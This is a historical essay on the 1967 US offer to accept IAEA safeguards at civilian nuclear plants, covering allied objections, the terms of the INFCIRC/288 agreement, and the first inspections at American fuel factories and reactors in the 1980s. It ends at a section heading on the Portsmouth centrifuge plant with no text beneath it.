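# The US voluntary offer to place civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards

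## Why states without nuclear weapons objected to being inspected alone

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear plants, except those with direct national security significance. No treaty obliged the United States to do this. Johnson was answering a complaint from industrial countries without nuclear weapons that only their plants would face inspection under a treaty then being negotiated. The offer took legal effect in December 1980, when an agreement between the United States and the agency came into force.

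*Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), by George Bunn, who helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for the United States, traces the origin of the IAEA, an intergovernmental body, to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal. After the proposal, the United States, and then the Soviet Union and France, supplied research reactors to other countries. The suppliers wanted some assurance that their customers would not use the fuel for bombs. Power reactors raise the same problem because a reactor that burns uranium also makes plutonium, which a state can separate from the spent fuel and use in a weapon. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, defines safeguards as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras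 and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made safeguards a general duty for most of the world. It divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards. Liou's *Legally bound* (2022) counts 186 of these states.

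### Safeguards at one reactor

The IAEA (1985) described its method for each type of plant in the booklet *IAEA Safeguards*. The simplest important case is a light-water power reactor. Its fuel comes in assemblies, large bundles of rods filled with low-enriched uranium, which normally stay in one piece while at the plant. Each assembly goes from a store for fresh fuel to the reactor core, then to a pond of water for spent fuel. Every twelve to eighteen months the operator shuts the reactor down for about six weeks and replaces between a fifth and a third of the fuel.

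The checks start with bookkeeping. The operator takes an opening stock, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves, and calculates how much uranium the reactor has consumed and how much plutonium it has made. The state reports these figures to the agency, which keeps a parallel set of accounts. Because assemblies are countable objects, the number in the books and the number in the building should agree exactly. (At a plant that handles powder or solutions they never quite agree, since no measurement is exact, and inspectors must judge whether the gap is error or theft.)

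After refuelling, and before the operator closes the reactor vessel, inspectors count the fuel assemblies in the store, the core and the pond, and test some of them to rule out dummies. Spent fuel in water gives off a blue glow, called Cerenkov light, which inspectors detect with a special viewer. *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) describes them doing this while leaning out over a pool 16 metres deep. A typical visit begins at nine in the morning with a short meeting and up to an hour on the accounts. The inspector then spends an hour having a radiation scan and putting on protective clothing, two to four hours in the reactor hall, and about as long again after lunch.

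Seals and cameras monitor the reactor between inspections. A seal on the shield over the reactor reveals whether anyone has opened it. Cameras film the spent-fuel pond, where a thief would need a large, heavy container to take fuel away. Inspectors return roughly every three months to check the seals and the film. The agency chose this interval with the time a state would need to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon parts in mind. Inspectors must be able to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", about 8 kilograms for plutonium, which is enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA estimated that a normal year's inspections at such a reactor would take 14 to 16 person-days, a person-day being one inspector at a facility for one day, though the rules allowed up to 50.

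The agency plans inspections by assuming that the operator is cheating and working out how. An operator might, for example, borrow fuel assemblies from a neighbouring plant on the day of the count, so inspectors may visit both plants at once. If inspectors find no sign of cheating in any of these checks, the agency can conclude with high confidence that the declared material is still where the state said it was.

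Safeguards detect the diversion of nuclear material and may deter it, but they do not physically stop it. They also reveal little about material that a state never declared. In 1985 the IAEA stated that its Statute did not let it search for clandestine nuclear activity. Later agreements widened its access, but for 31 states that had not accepted the wider access, the IAEA still concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use in its report on 2024. The system also depends on states' consent. In November 2026 Iran was keeping inspectors out of an enrichment plant and had not shown them its design, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

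### Article III and the case for inspecting only some states

Article III of the NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s and covers all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful activities. Under the model, the only purpose of safeguards is to verify that this material is not used in nuclear explosives. Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept such safeguards on their own territory.

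The NPT required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons because it aimed to stop new states from getting the bomb. Inspectors in West Germany could detect a breach of the treaty, such as moving plutonium from a power station to a weapons workshop. The same move by the United States would not breach the NPT, which lets it have weapons and doesn't limit what it makes them from. Von Baeckmann (1988), then an adviser in the IAEA's safeguards department, conceded in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* that inspections in such states make no direct contribution to non-proliferation. The Soviet Union also refused inspection of even its peaceful plants, as Bunn recalls, so an article that treated all states alike had little chance of being adopted.

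The argument is sound about the purpose of inspections, but much of the complaint was about their side effects on the plants inspected. A German reactor builder would have inspectors in its plant, whatever their purpose, while an American firm competing for the same export order would not.

### The parts of the complaint

West Germany, Italy and Japan were among the states that pressed Washington hardest. An official history of the negotiations, released by the U.S. State Department, lists all three under the heading "Problem Countries", together with Australia, Brazil, India, Israel, Romania and Yugoslavia. Their objections differed widely, and inspecting American plants too was more likely to satisfy some than others.

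One objection was cost. Von Baeckmann records the view of several industrial states that safeguards would put an extra economic burden on their nuclear industries. This looks exaggerated given that inspections in the 1980s took 14 to 16 person-days, much of that around a shutdown, when the reactor makes no electricity anyway, but nobody had such a figure in 1967. The rules then in force, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints, let the number of routine inspections rise with the amount of material, up to twelve a year, and gave inspectors access at all times once a reactor passed 60 "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, effective kilograms are the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A core of 80 tonnes at 3 per cent comes to 80,000 × 0.03², or 72, so a large power station could easily pass the threshold above which the number of inspections had no upper limit.

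INFCIRC/153 later capped inspection of a reactor at 50 person-days a year. The ceiling stayed high for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, at 30 times the square root of the effective kilograms and never below 450 person-days. A plant with a throughput of 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year could face some 950 person-days, or between two and three inspectors on site every day. These were the plants where the burden of inspection might matter, and West Germany was determined to keep its right to build them.

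Inspecting American plants would add inspection days in the United States without reducing those in Germany. Reciprocity can therefore remedy a competitive disadvantage only to the extent that inspectors actually visit American plants, particularly those that compete with foreign ones.

The fear for industrial secrets was tied to the Cold War. The IAEA recruited inspectors from its member states, including the Soviet Union, and Bunn remembers that West Germany and Italy opposed inspection by people who might be Soviet nationals. Hughes (1967), in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a memorandum from the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported the same worry among members of the Bundestag and scientists. Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, raised industrial espionage with the American secretaries of state and defence in Washington on 8 and 9 February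 1967, according to a chronology at the National Security Archive. German officials disagreed about the danger. An Australian diplomatic cable, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, records one of them contradicting an ambassador who had called the espionage question dead.

Western governments replied that a state could veto any particular inspector and that the procedures gave no opening for espionage. INFCIRC/153 retains the veto, although the agency's Board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections. It also allows a state to keep its most sensitive design drawings on its own premises and to request a special accounting boundary around a process step that involves commercial secrets. These provisions probably did more for a worried manufacturer than any inspection in America could, since admitting a Soviet inspector to an American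 plant would not protect secrets at a German one. But if the United States, which had many nuclear secrets to lose, admitted the same inspectors to comparable plants, it would be harder to argue that inspections exposed secrets. American manufacturers would also face whatever risk remained, as their foreign competitors did.

Werner Marx, a defence expert in the governing Christian Democratic party, warned that the Soviet Union could hamper West German research by alleging that civilian projects were secretly military. Inspecting the United States as well would not have removed this fear, because the same accusation could not hurt a country that openly had nuclear weapons. Nor would it have addressed the worry about "spin-off", the civilian know-how that weapon states were thought to gain from their military work. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told Christian Democratic deputies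 that the treaty would harm German industry and science, but the reactor specialist Karl Wirtz assured a cabinet committee that the lack of spin-off would do no real damage.

Status was also a concern. Hughes judged that the economic objections, however sincere, were not the core of West German opposition, which was psychological, political and military. Many West Germans believed that the treaty would permanently rank their country below Britain and France. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, told an American colleague that it would "institutionalize inequality". Hughes's assessment is an American reading of an ally's motives, written nine months before Johnson's offer, and Brandt's talks in Washington suggest that the industrial complaint was a separate concern. But Bunn, who took part in the negotiations, similarly writes that West German and Italian doubts included whether to give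 up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday.

In 1969 Japan argued for equal treatment with the United States and the other nuclear powers over inspections, according to declassified papers described in The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012). When Washington resisted, Japan asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose own inspectors already checked plants in its member states. Japan was therefore comparing itself with its European competitors as well as with the United States, and an American offer could address only the comparison with the United States.

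Reciprocal inspection can remove the inequality in which only states without nuclear weapons have foreign inspectors in their power stations. It leaves a larger inequality in place, because the United States keeps its weapons and the military plants that supply them. For some governments, this larger inequality was nearly all that mattered. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* record that Indira Gandhi opposed the treaty because it would close off India's option to build nuclear weapons, with China and Pakistan as neighbours, and that Brazil called it an affront to sovereignty and wanted to keep the right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Inspecting American reactors would not have met either objection.

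### Four senses of "substantive"

Whether Johnson's offer had substance depends on which of these grievances is being considered and on what "substance" means. The word has at least four possible meanings, concerning law, industry, evidence and diplomacy, and an offer could satisfy one but not another.

- The offer binds the United States if it creates obligations that an American government cannot drop or narrow whenever it likes.
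- It equalises burdens if American plants bear costs, interruptions and exposure comparable to those of their competitors in non-nuclear-weapon states.
- It verifies something if the inspections establish a fact about American nuclear material that other states would otherwise have to take on trust.
- It persuades others if some state accepted the treaty or its safeguards, or accepted them sooner, because the United States had made the offer.

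## What the agreement lets the agency inspect and lets the United States withhold

Johnson made his offer in a single sentence, and it was to take effect once other states were accepting safeguards under the treaty. The offer did not specify who would judge which plants had direct national security significance, how many plants the agency would inspect, who would pay, or whether the government could take uranium back out of an inspected plant. It took thirteen years and a week to settle these points and bring the agreement into force. The answers determine how far the offer binds the United States and how evenly it spreads the burden of inspection.

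### Thirteen years from speech to treaty

The NPT came into force in March 1970. On 2 April the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the agency, asked governments for their views on safeguards under the treaty, according to a submission to the Australian foreign minister (Corkery, 1970, *Submission from Corkery to McMahon*). A Safeguards Committee of nearly 50 governments began work in June and finished in March 1971. Its main task was to write the model agreement, INFCIRC/153. It also had to consider the American offer and a similar one that Britain made two days after Johnson's, because somebody would have to pay for the inspections.

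The committee recognised that the eligible plants in the two countries would equal in number all the plants in all the non-nuclear-weapon states, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history that accompanies the treaty text. Inspecting them all would therefore double the agency's safeguards budget. This estimate is rough because it treats all plants as equally expensive to inspect, although under the committee's own rules a large plutonium plant could take nineteen times as many person-days as a reactor. But the increase would plainly have been large, and West Germany and Japan, which had complained of being inspected alone, would have had to help pay for inspections of their American competitors.

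Australia had worried about the cost from the start. The Australian Government's *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) warned that extending the existing system to the world's growing nuclear industries could make it extremely expensive within twenty years, and that it would probably work inefficiently. The Australian Government's *Brief for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) said that neither the agency's regular budget nor the non-nuclear-weapon states should pay for safeguards in nuclear-weapon states. Delegates were to make this point without suggesting that Australia opposed such safeguards. The American agreement did not follow this principle. Under it, each side bears its own expenses, so the agency pays for its own inspectors, and the obvious way to limit that cost was to carry out fewer inspections.

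Australia then led several non-nuclear-weapon states in proposing that the agency fully inspect only American and British plants with advanced designs or plants that were sensitive in terms of international competition. Other eligible plants would receive less than full inspection. Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had all pressed the original complaint, endorsed the proposal.

The proposal addressed the commercial part of the complaint quite well. German and American manufacturers of reactor fuel competed for export orders, and under this plan both would have inspectors in their factories. An American utility with an ordinary reactor sold its electricity at home, so it took few customers from German utilities whether or not it was inspected. But the compromise would treat utilities unequally, since inspectors would visit every German power reactor and, if the agency kept to the Australian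 criteria, few American ones.

Australia and several other states also wanted every eligible plant to carry some burden. Further consultations produced a plan in which plants without full inspections would send the IAEA their design information, let inspectors verify it, keep accounts and submit reports. The IAEA feared that this would overwhelm its staff, so the negotiators let the agency choose which plants would have to report. They put these lighter requirements in a separate reporting protocol. The State Department is the source for this account, in which the agency, not Washington, wanted the reporting duty cut back, but the Australian papers confirm that other governments were also worried about the cost of safeguards.

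The IAEA Board approved the agreement and protocol on 17 September 1976, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency-United States* (1977). The agency's Director General told the Board that in choosing plants the agency would observe the Australian criteria and take into account the need to avoid discrimination among American firms. The agreement contains a clause on discrimination but no instruction to prefer advanced or competitively sensitive plants. Australia's compromise therefore depends on the Director General's statement to the Board, which a successor could set aside more easily than a clause in the treaty.

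The United States and the IAEA signed the agreement in Vienna on 18 November 1977, and it went to the Senate on 9 February 1978. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations held hearings in June and December 1979, published as *IAEA safeguards agreement* (1979) and *U.S.-IAEA treaty* (1980). On 2 July 1980 the Senate gave its consent unanimously, but with "understandings" about how the government would carry out the agreement. One required the president to set up a body to coordinate the departments involved.

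The United States set up a steering group for policy, a working group to monitor the agreement and a team to negotiate the details with the IAEA, all chaired by the State Department. Houck's *L'offre volontaire des Etats-Unis*, a 1985 article by a safeguards specialist at the American arms control agency, lists the Department of Energy, the arms control agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, as members of all three. The National Security Council also sat on the steering group. The Department of Defense took part when that group decided on changes to the list of plants open to inspection, which gave the armed forces a say in where to draw the line between civilian and military plants.

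The Senate's resolution also calls for certain notifications and explanations to Congress. President Trump later delegated this task to the secretary of state in *Delegation of Authority to Submit to the Congress the Notifications and Explanations*. The agreement came into force on 9 December 1980.

### One reactor from listing to removal

The IAEA published the agreement as INFCIRC/288, *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*. It divides decisions between the United States and the agency. Suppose an American electricity company owns a light-water reactor with no military role.

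The agency may choose a reactor only if it is on the eligible list. Article 1 requires the United States to list the facilities that are not associated with "activities of direct national security significance". The agreement does not define that phrase. The United States alone decides which facilities meet that description, and the agency cannot add a plant. The first list, in December 1980, had more than 200 entries. In 2008 the NRC's *International Safeguards* put the number at about 265, including about 240 licensed by the NRC.

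A plant on the list has no duties under the agreement or the reporting protocol until the agency chooses it. Houck recalls that the government considered collecting design information from every eligible plant in advance and tried this with Department of Energy facilities. It dropped the idea because most plants would wait years to be selected, and by then the information would be out of date.

The agency then selects plants from the current list, without having to give a reason or get American consent. Article 2(c) requires it to do so in a way that both sides agree takes into account an American requirement to avoid discrimination between "commercial firms similarly situated". The United States therefore has some influence over the method of selection, but not over the choice of a particular plant. The clause could help a company if the agency kept inspecting its reactor and never those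 of a domestic rival. It covers only American firms, so a German manufacturer could not invoke it against an American competitor that had not been inspected.

The agency might begin by placing the reactor under the reporting protocol. The company would then supply design information and keep records for at least five years. It would report each change in its stock of nuclear material, through the US government, within thirty days of the end of the month. Inspectors could visit to check the design information, with at least a week's notice, but would make no routine inspections. The negotiators expected plants to start under this protocol and move to full safeguards later, with much of the paperwork already done. According to Houck, the agency did not follow that order in the first four years. The agency can also move plants from full inspection to reporting only.

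If the agency selects the reactor for full safeguards, the NRC notifies the company, which fills in a questionnaire describing the plant and how material moves through it. Within thirty days of the end of the month of selection, the United States must send the agency an initial report on all the nuclear material there. The two sides then negotiate a "facility attachment", which applies the general rules to the plant and specifies, among other things, the points to which routine inspectors have access.

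The United States and the agency are supposed to make every effort to finish the attachment in ninety days. Houck describes delays at this stage as perhaps the most irritating part of the process. They usually came from a slow exchange of drafts rather than serious disagreement, and few operators understood IAEA safeguards when the agency chose their plants. A government could not keep inspectors out by dragging out the talks, because the agency may start inspecting before the attachment is ready. Until it is ready, inspectors can go wherever the initial report shows that safeguarded material is present, so an operator has more control over their movements once the attachment exists.

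From this point, Article 3(c) requires the agency to follow the same procedures at the American reactor as at similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states such as Germany. The ceiling of 50 person-days of inspection a year also applies. The agency normally gives a week's notice of a routine inspection at a reactor, though it may carry out some inspections unannounced. American officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. The United States can also ask for consultations if it thinks the agency is concentrating too heavily on particular plants.

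The United States has the same veto over individual inspectors as other states. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told the Senate that the United States could reject a Russian inspector, according to an Australian government brief from April 1969 reproduced in Reynolds and Lee's *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974* (2013). The United States could therefore keep Soviet inspectors away from American companies, but Germany could do the same for German companies, which feared such inspectors.

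If the government decides to extract the plutonium in the reactor's spent fuel and use it in weapons, Article 12 requires it to notify the agency before withdrawing the fuel. Safeguards on that fuel end when it leaves. The government does not need permission or have to give a reason, and the article sets no minimum period of notice. If the fuel goes to another plant on the eligible list, Article 12 does not require notice, though the company's accounts would show the shipment. Safeguards would continue there only if the agency had also selected that plant.

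Either side can end inspections of a reactor. The agency may stop inspecting it at any time, for instance to free inspectors for another plant, and the United States may take it off the eligible list. To remove a plant that is under inspection, the United States must tell the agency in advance which plant it is removing, when it will do so, and the amount and composition of the nuclear material inside. In "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define, it can remove the plant without advance notice.

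It is unclear how freely the United States can remove a plant. The State Department history describes removal as a remedy for when a plant becomes associated with national security activities. Article 1(b) is broader and lets the United States add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". But in Article 1(a) the United States promises to permit safeguards in all its facilities except those with a national security connection. If it removed a reactor merely because the operator no longer wanted inspections, the agency could argue that it had broken this promise and take the dispute to a tribunal whose decisions bind both sides. The agency would probably struggle to win, since the government could reply that the plant had acquired a military significance and that the details were secret.

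### What a comprehensive safeguards agreement requires instead

Non-nuclear-weapon states conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements, which follow the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). The American agreement uses much of the model's technical text with little change, including the rules on accounts, measurements and access. It differs mainly in what the agency is trying to find out and how much of the country it can look at.

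| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | American agreement (INFCIRC/288) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of verification | To check that nuclear material does not go into nuclear explosives | To check that material does not leave safeguarded activities except as the agreement allows |
| Coverage | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Material in plants that the agency has selected |
| Who decides on coverage | The agreement itself, since it covers everything peaceful | The United States decides which plants are eligible, and the agency chooses among them |
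| Withdrawal of material | Never for explosives; for other military uses, such as submarine fuel, only under an arrangement with the agency | For any purpose, normally after notice to the agency |
| Right or duty to safeguard | The agency has both a right and an obligation | The agency has a right but generally no obligation |
| Duration | As long as the state belongs to the NPT | The same, but either side can leave on six months' notice if talks about changes fail |

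The difference in purpose limits what an inspection in the United States can establish. Under Article 28, inspectors look for withdrawals "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Those terms permit withdrawal after notice, so inspectors can catch only a withdrawal that the United States has concealed. If they find nothing wrong at the imaginary reactor, they can conclude that the declared fuel is still there or that the United States properly accounted for its removal, but not that American civilian plutonium stays out of weapons, which the agreement does not require.

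The inspections are also limited because they cover only some plants. In West Germany, spent fuel that leaves one safeguarded plant for another should appear in the second plant's accounts, where inspectors can check it. In the United States, inspectors cannot follow the fuel to a plant the agency has not selected. The inspections therefore give other states some evidence about individual plants but very little about the country as a whole. This limit is intentional, and the preamble acknowledges that the agreement has a different purpose from agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states.

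Houck writes that the agency "generally" has no obligation to inspect, and the qualifier probably reflects Article 22. That article suspends safeguards in the United States under its earlier safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but requires the two sides to keep material of at least equivalent amount and composition under safeguards instead. The agency therefore has a minimum amount of material to safeguard, though perhaps a very small one, since one of the existing obligations concerned just two kilograms of plutonium.

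The agreement requires the United States to admit inspectors to a selected plant and supply the accounts while the plant remains on the list. The Board can demand a remedy if it finds that the United States has not complied, and can eventually report the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. To end these obligations at a plant without breaking the agreement, the government has to remove the plant from the list, which the agency would notice.

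The American commitment is less durable than that of a non-nuclear-weapon state, which can end its safeguards agreement only by leaving the NPT. Article 26 ties the American agreement to membership of the NPT, but it also lets either party request changes to keep the agreement serving its original purpose. If the two cannot agree, either can leave on six months' notice. An American government could therefore end the arrangement lawfully within a year or so, though it would first have to explain to the agency what was wrong with it. The other four nuclear-weapon states have their own voluntary offer agreements, whose obligations differ in ways that are not widely understood, according to *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements* (Adams, 2017).

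### Whether the exceptions empty the offer

A sceptic can make a strong case from these clauses, because the United States writes the list, interprets the national security exclusion, and can withdraw either the plant or the material in it. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Safeguards* describes the nuclear-weapon states as having opened some civilian facilities "in the name of the appearance of equality". Australian officials had identified part of the problem in an April 1969 brief. They wrote that the American and British delegations at the United Nations regarded the danger of industrial espionage as insignificant or exaggerated, but that these two countries were in a special position because they had reserved the right to withhold any activity affecting their security. The two countries could dismiss the risk more easily because they could keep their most sensitive plants closed to inspectors.

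The reply to the sceptic is that the agreement had a different purpose. Its preamble gives the aim as encouraging states to join the NPT by demonstrating that safeguards would not put them at a "commercial disadvantage". Whether the agreement demonstrates this depends on the burden that safeguards place on American companies, not on where American plutonium ends up.

This reply seems convincing on the right to withdraw material. An inspection interrupts work at a fuel factory in the same way whether or not the government may later use the uranium in a bomb. The operator must still open its books and let inspectors weigh and sample its material. Withdrawal would matter commercially only if the government used it to help a company avoid inspections. Moving fuel out of a plant would be a strange and expensive way to do that, since the government could remove the whole plant from the list.

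The reply works less well for the national security exclusion, because some plants served both military and commercial customers. The clearest example is uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The American gaseous diffusion plants had enriched uranium for weapons, but they also sold enrichment to power companies at home and abroad, in competition with European suppliers. The State Department history, written after 1994, still describes the United States as "working to place" these plants under IAEA safeguards. A newer centrifuge plant did go on the list in 1983. The exclusion was narrowly worded, but it covered some of the enrichment plants that mattered most for competition, so a foreign competitor had grounds for complaint even if the American security concern was genuine.

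Because the agency is free not to inspect eligible American reactors, the average inspection burden can be lower in the United States than in Germany. Suppose that a year's inspections take 15 person-days at a typical reactor, and that the agency inspects every German reactor but only one in ten of the eligible American ones. The average burden is then 15 person-days per reactor in Germany and 1.5 in the United States. The two would be equal only if the agency inspected every eligible American reactor. Achieving this strict equality by inspecting all eligible American and British plants would have doubled the safeguards budget, an expense that the complaining states themselves preferred not to pay.

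Australia's criteria were less demanding and sought equal treatment only for plants that competed internationally. The preamble can support an even more modest reading, because it refers to "demonstrating" that there is no disadvantage. If inspectors applied the usual procedures at a few American factories and the owners lost little production time and no secrets, German and Japanese companies would have some reason to think that they would not suffer either. American companies had a strong incentive to complain to Congress if the inspections went badly. Such a demonstration requires suitable plants and the same procedures as abroad, and Article 3(c) guarantees the procedures.

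A successful demonstration can show that inspections cost little, but American firms would still bear that cost less often than their competitors. This would matter little if inspections proved cheap and harmless. But if they proved expensive, those competitors could rightly object that most American firms were avoiding inspection, and the agreement would not oblige the agency to inspect more American plants.

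## What inspectors did at American plants

The IAEA made its first selection in February 1981, two months after the agreement came into force. It chose a factory at Richland, Washington, where the Exxon Nuclear Company made fuel for power reactors, and two reactors, Rancho Seco in California and Trojan in Oregon. According to Houck, whose 1985 article is the main source on these years, the IAEA chose these reactors because they were in the same region as the factory, which made inspections easier to organise.

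In July 1983 the agency chose a second factory and two more reactors. Combustion Engineering's factory in Connecticut made the fuel for both reactors, so inspectors could check fuel at the factory and again at the power station. In November the agency stopped inspecting the first three plants. A third set came under safeguards in early 1986, according to the conference paper *Safeguards implementation at US facilities during 1986 and 1987*. The agency kept changing plants about every two years until 1988, according to the history by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

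| Safeguards began | Fuel factory | Power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Exxon Nuclear, Washington | Rancho Seco, California; Trojan, Oregon |
| 1983 | Combustion Engineering, Connecticut | Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, Arkansas; San Onofre 2, California |
| 1986 | Westinghouse, South Carolina | Salem 1, New Jersey; Turkey Point 4, Florida |

The agency rotated its selections because the agreement has a clause against discrimination between similar American firms. According to Case and Sanders in *Technology Development for the US/DOE CRWMS*, the agency also generally picked plants that let it test new techniques, resembled ones it would have to safeguard in other countries, or traded internationally. The factories fit the criteria that Australia had proposed, since they competed for foreign orders. The ordinary power reactors fit them less well, and inspecting them probably helped the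 agency more than it helped foreign utilities.

Fuel factories that were not under inspection came under the lighter reporting protocol. Exxon's factory moved to the protocol when its inspections ended. The Babcock and Wilcox factory in Virginia, the Westinghouse factory in South Carolina and the General Electric factory in North Carolina also came under it. By the end of 1984, all five American factories making low-enriched fuel for power reactors had duties under either the agreement or the protocol.

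The sources give different dates for the start of this second kind of selection. The State Department history says that the agency chose two factories under the protocol in early 1982. Houck dates the choice of Babcock and Wilcox and Westinghouse to July 1983, and General Electric to December 1984. His dates seem more reliable, because he wrote within two years of the events and names each factory, while the State Department wrote at least nine years later and names none. The difference has some bearing on fairness, because if Houck is right, Exxon was the only American fuel maker with any duties to the IAEA for almost two and a half years, rather than about one.

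The agency also inspected a small government store of plutonium at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The store's selection in August 1981 met an obligation, inherited from an older agreement involving Japan, to keep about two kilograms of plutonium under safeguards. The agency dropped the store in October 1984, after the plutonium had left the country.

### Following uranium through the Richland factory

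A fuel factory is harder to check than a reactor. Uranium arrives as uranium hexafluoride, a compound shipped in steel cylinders, and the factory turns it into oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, loads the pellets into metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies. Some material sticks to equipment or ends up as scrap. Inspectors therefore had to measure the uranium in several forms. They tested a random sample of items at each stage so that the operator could not predict which ones they would pick.

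Inspectors began with the factory's records. They then weighed cylinders of uranium hexafluoride with load cells, a kind of electronic scale, and used a radiation detector outside the cylinders to measure the enrichment of the contents. The cylinder wall absorbs some of the radiation, so they also measured the wall's thickness with ultrasound. They took a limited number of gas samples where the hexafluoride entered the process.

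Inspectors watched the operator weigh the oxide powder, checked its enrichment with a portable meter and sent samples to the agency's laboratory. They weighed and sampled pellets in the same way. Finished rods went through the factory's own scanner. Relying on the operator's instrument is a weakness, but inspectors could check it against surplus or rejected rods, which the factory took apart so that they could weigh and sample the pellets inside. For complete assemblies, they used a neutron collar, a ring of instruments that fits around the assembly and measures how much fissile uranium it contains.

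Inspectors did all of this most thoroughly once a year, when the factory took stock of its uranium. The yearly inventory averaged 34 person-days. Shorter visits, about every two and a half months, took around five person-days each.

The inventory was also the inspection most likely to interrupt production, so Exxon and the agency scheduled it around a weekend. Exxon started its own count just before the normal weekend shutdown and gave inspectors the figures for each part of the factory as soon as they were ready. Inspectors checked one area while the staff counted the next, and by working through the evenings and the weekend they finished without delaying the restart. Houck credits the operator's close cooperation, so a less willing company, or a factory that ran through the weekend, might have lost more time.

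### Inspections at the reactors and the total effort

Inspectors visited the two reactors every two months, and each visit took one to six person-days. On routine visits, they checked records, seals and cameras. During an inventory, they counted the fuel assemblies and read the identification numbers on a random sample. They also tested a sample, using a neutron collar for fresh fuel and a Cerenkov viewer for spent fuel.

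Inspectors spent an average of 20 person-days a year at Rancho Seco and 25 at Trojan. Trojan took longer because its owner kept some files at its head office. Both figures were above the IAEA's norm of 14 to 16 person-days but well below the ceiling of 50.

Houck puts the agency's total effort in the United States at nearly 100 person-days a year, and his figures for individual plants add up to about that. Inspectors visited the Exxon factory every two and a half months, or nearly five times a year. If one of those visits coincided with the inventory, which took 34 person-days, the four shorter visits, at five person-days each, bring the factory's total to 54. The reactors add 45, and the Argonne store, where one inspector spent a day twice a year, adds two, for a total of 101.

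An inspector based in Vienna averaged 50 days a year at plants, so the American programme occupied about two inspectors. More than half of their time went to the one factory. This suited the aim of showing foreign manufacturers what safeguards were like.

Accounting for nuclear material caused more trouble than inspections did. The United States already had a computerised national tracking system, which covered far more than the agreement did and differed from the IAEA's system in important ways. The government kept this system rather than rebuild it, and wrote special reporting rules for selected plants. The national system then converted the plants' figures into the IAEA's format and put them on magnetic tape. At factories, this made it awkward for operators and inspectors to match the plant's own books with the reports in Vienna. One operator suggested keeping two sets of reports, one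 for Washington and one for the IAEA. Late entries and errors added to the problem until better software and clearer instructions reduced it.

Inspectors also ran into smaller problems. American customs held up the agency's equipment until someone found a 1957 regulation that exempted it. Plants changed their operating schedules at the last minute, after inspectors had made their travel plans. At one plant, the government had to intervene to stop health and safety rules from restricting the inspectors' right of access.

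### How much the inspections cost the operators

By 1985 only Exxon had estimated what inspections cost it, and its figure was 0.1 per cent of the total cost of making its fuel. If that is even roughly correct, the fear that safeguards would burden industry was greatly exaggerated for fuel factories like Exxon's.

The figure needs some care because Houck worked for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the American government body with the most reason to want safeguards to look painless. The agency also paid Exxon to write a public report on the inspections, and company staff presented their experience at professional meetings in the United States and Europe. In 1984 the factory hosted a demonstration for the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards. Exxon was therefore a showcase, and a plant with less cooperative management might have had higher costs. Houck gives no figures for the two reactors.

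On the other hand, a company that disliked inspections would have had good reason to exaggerate their cost, particularly while its American rivals were not being inspected. The estimate also fits the rest of the account, in which inspectors spent about 54 person-days a year in a large factory, did most of the disruptive work at weekends and measured only samples. Even if the true cost was five times Exxon's estimate, it would have been half of one per cent.

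Because inspections cost so little, the rotation is unlikely to decide who wins an export order. If the five American factories took equal turns, each would have inspectors for one year in five, while a similar German factory would have them every year. On Exxon's figures, the American factory would average about 11 person-days of inspection a year and the German one 54. The difference in cost would be less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of fabrication, which is only part of what an electricity company pays for fuel.

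The Richland plant handled low-enriched uranium, which is among the less sensitive materials that the agency safeguards. Under the American programme, the agency inspected no commercial plant that separated plutonium from spent fuel. West Germany had most reason to fear the burden of inspection at plants of that kind, so the American experience left part of its complaint untested.

### Secrets and the Portsmouth centrifuge plant

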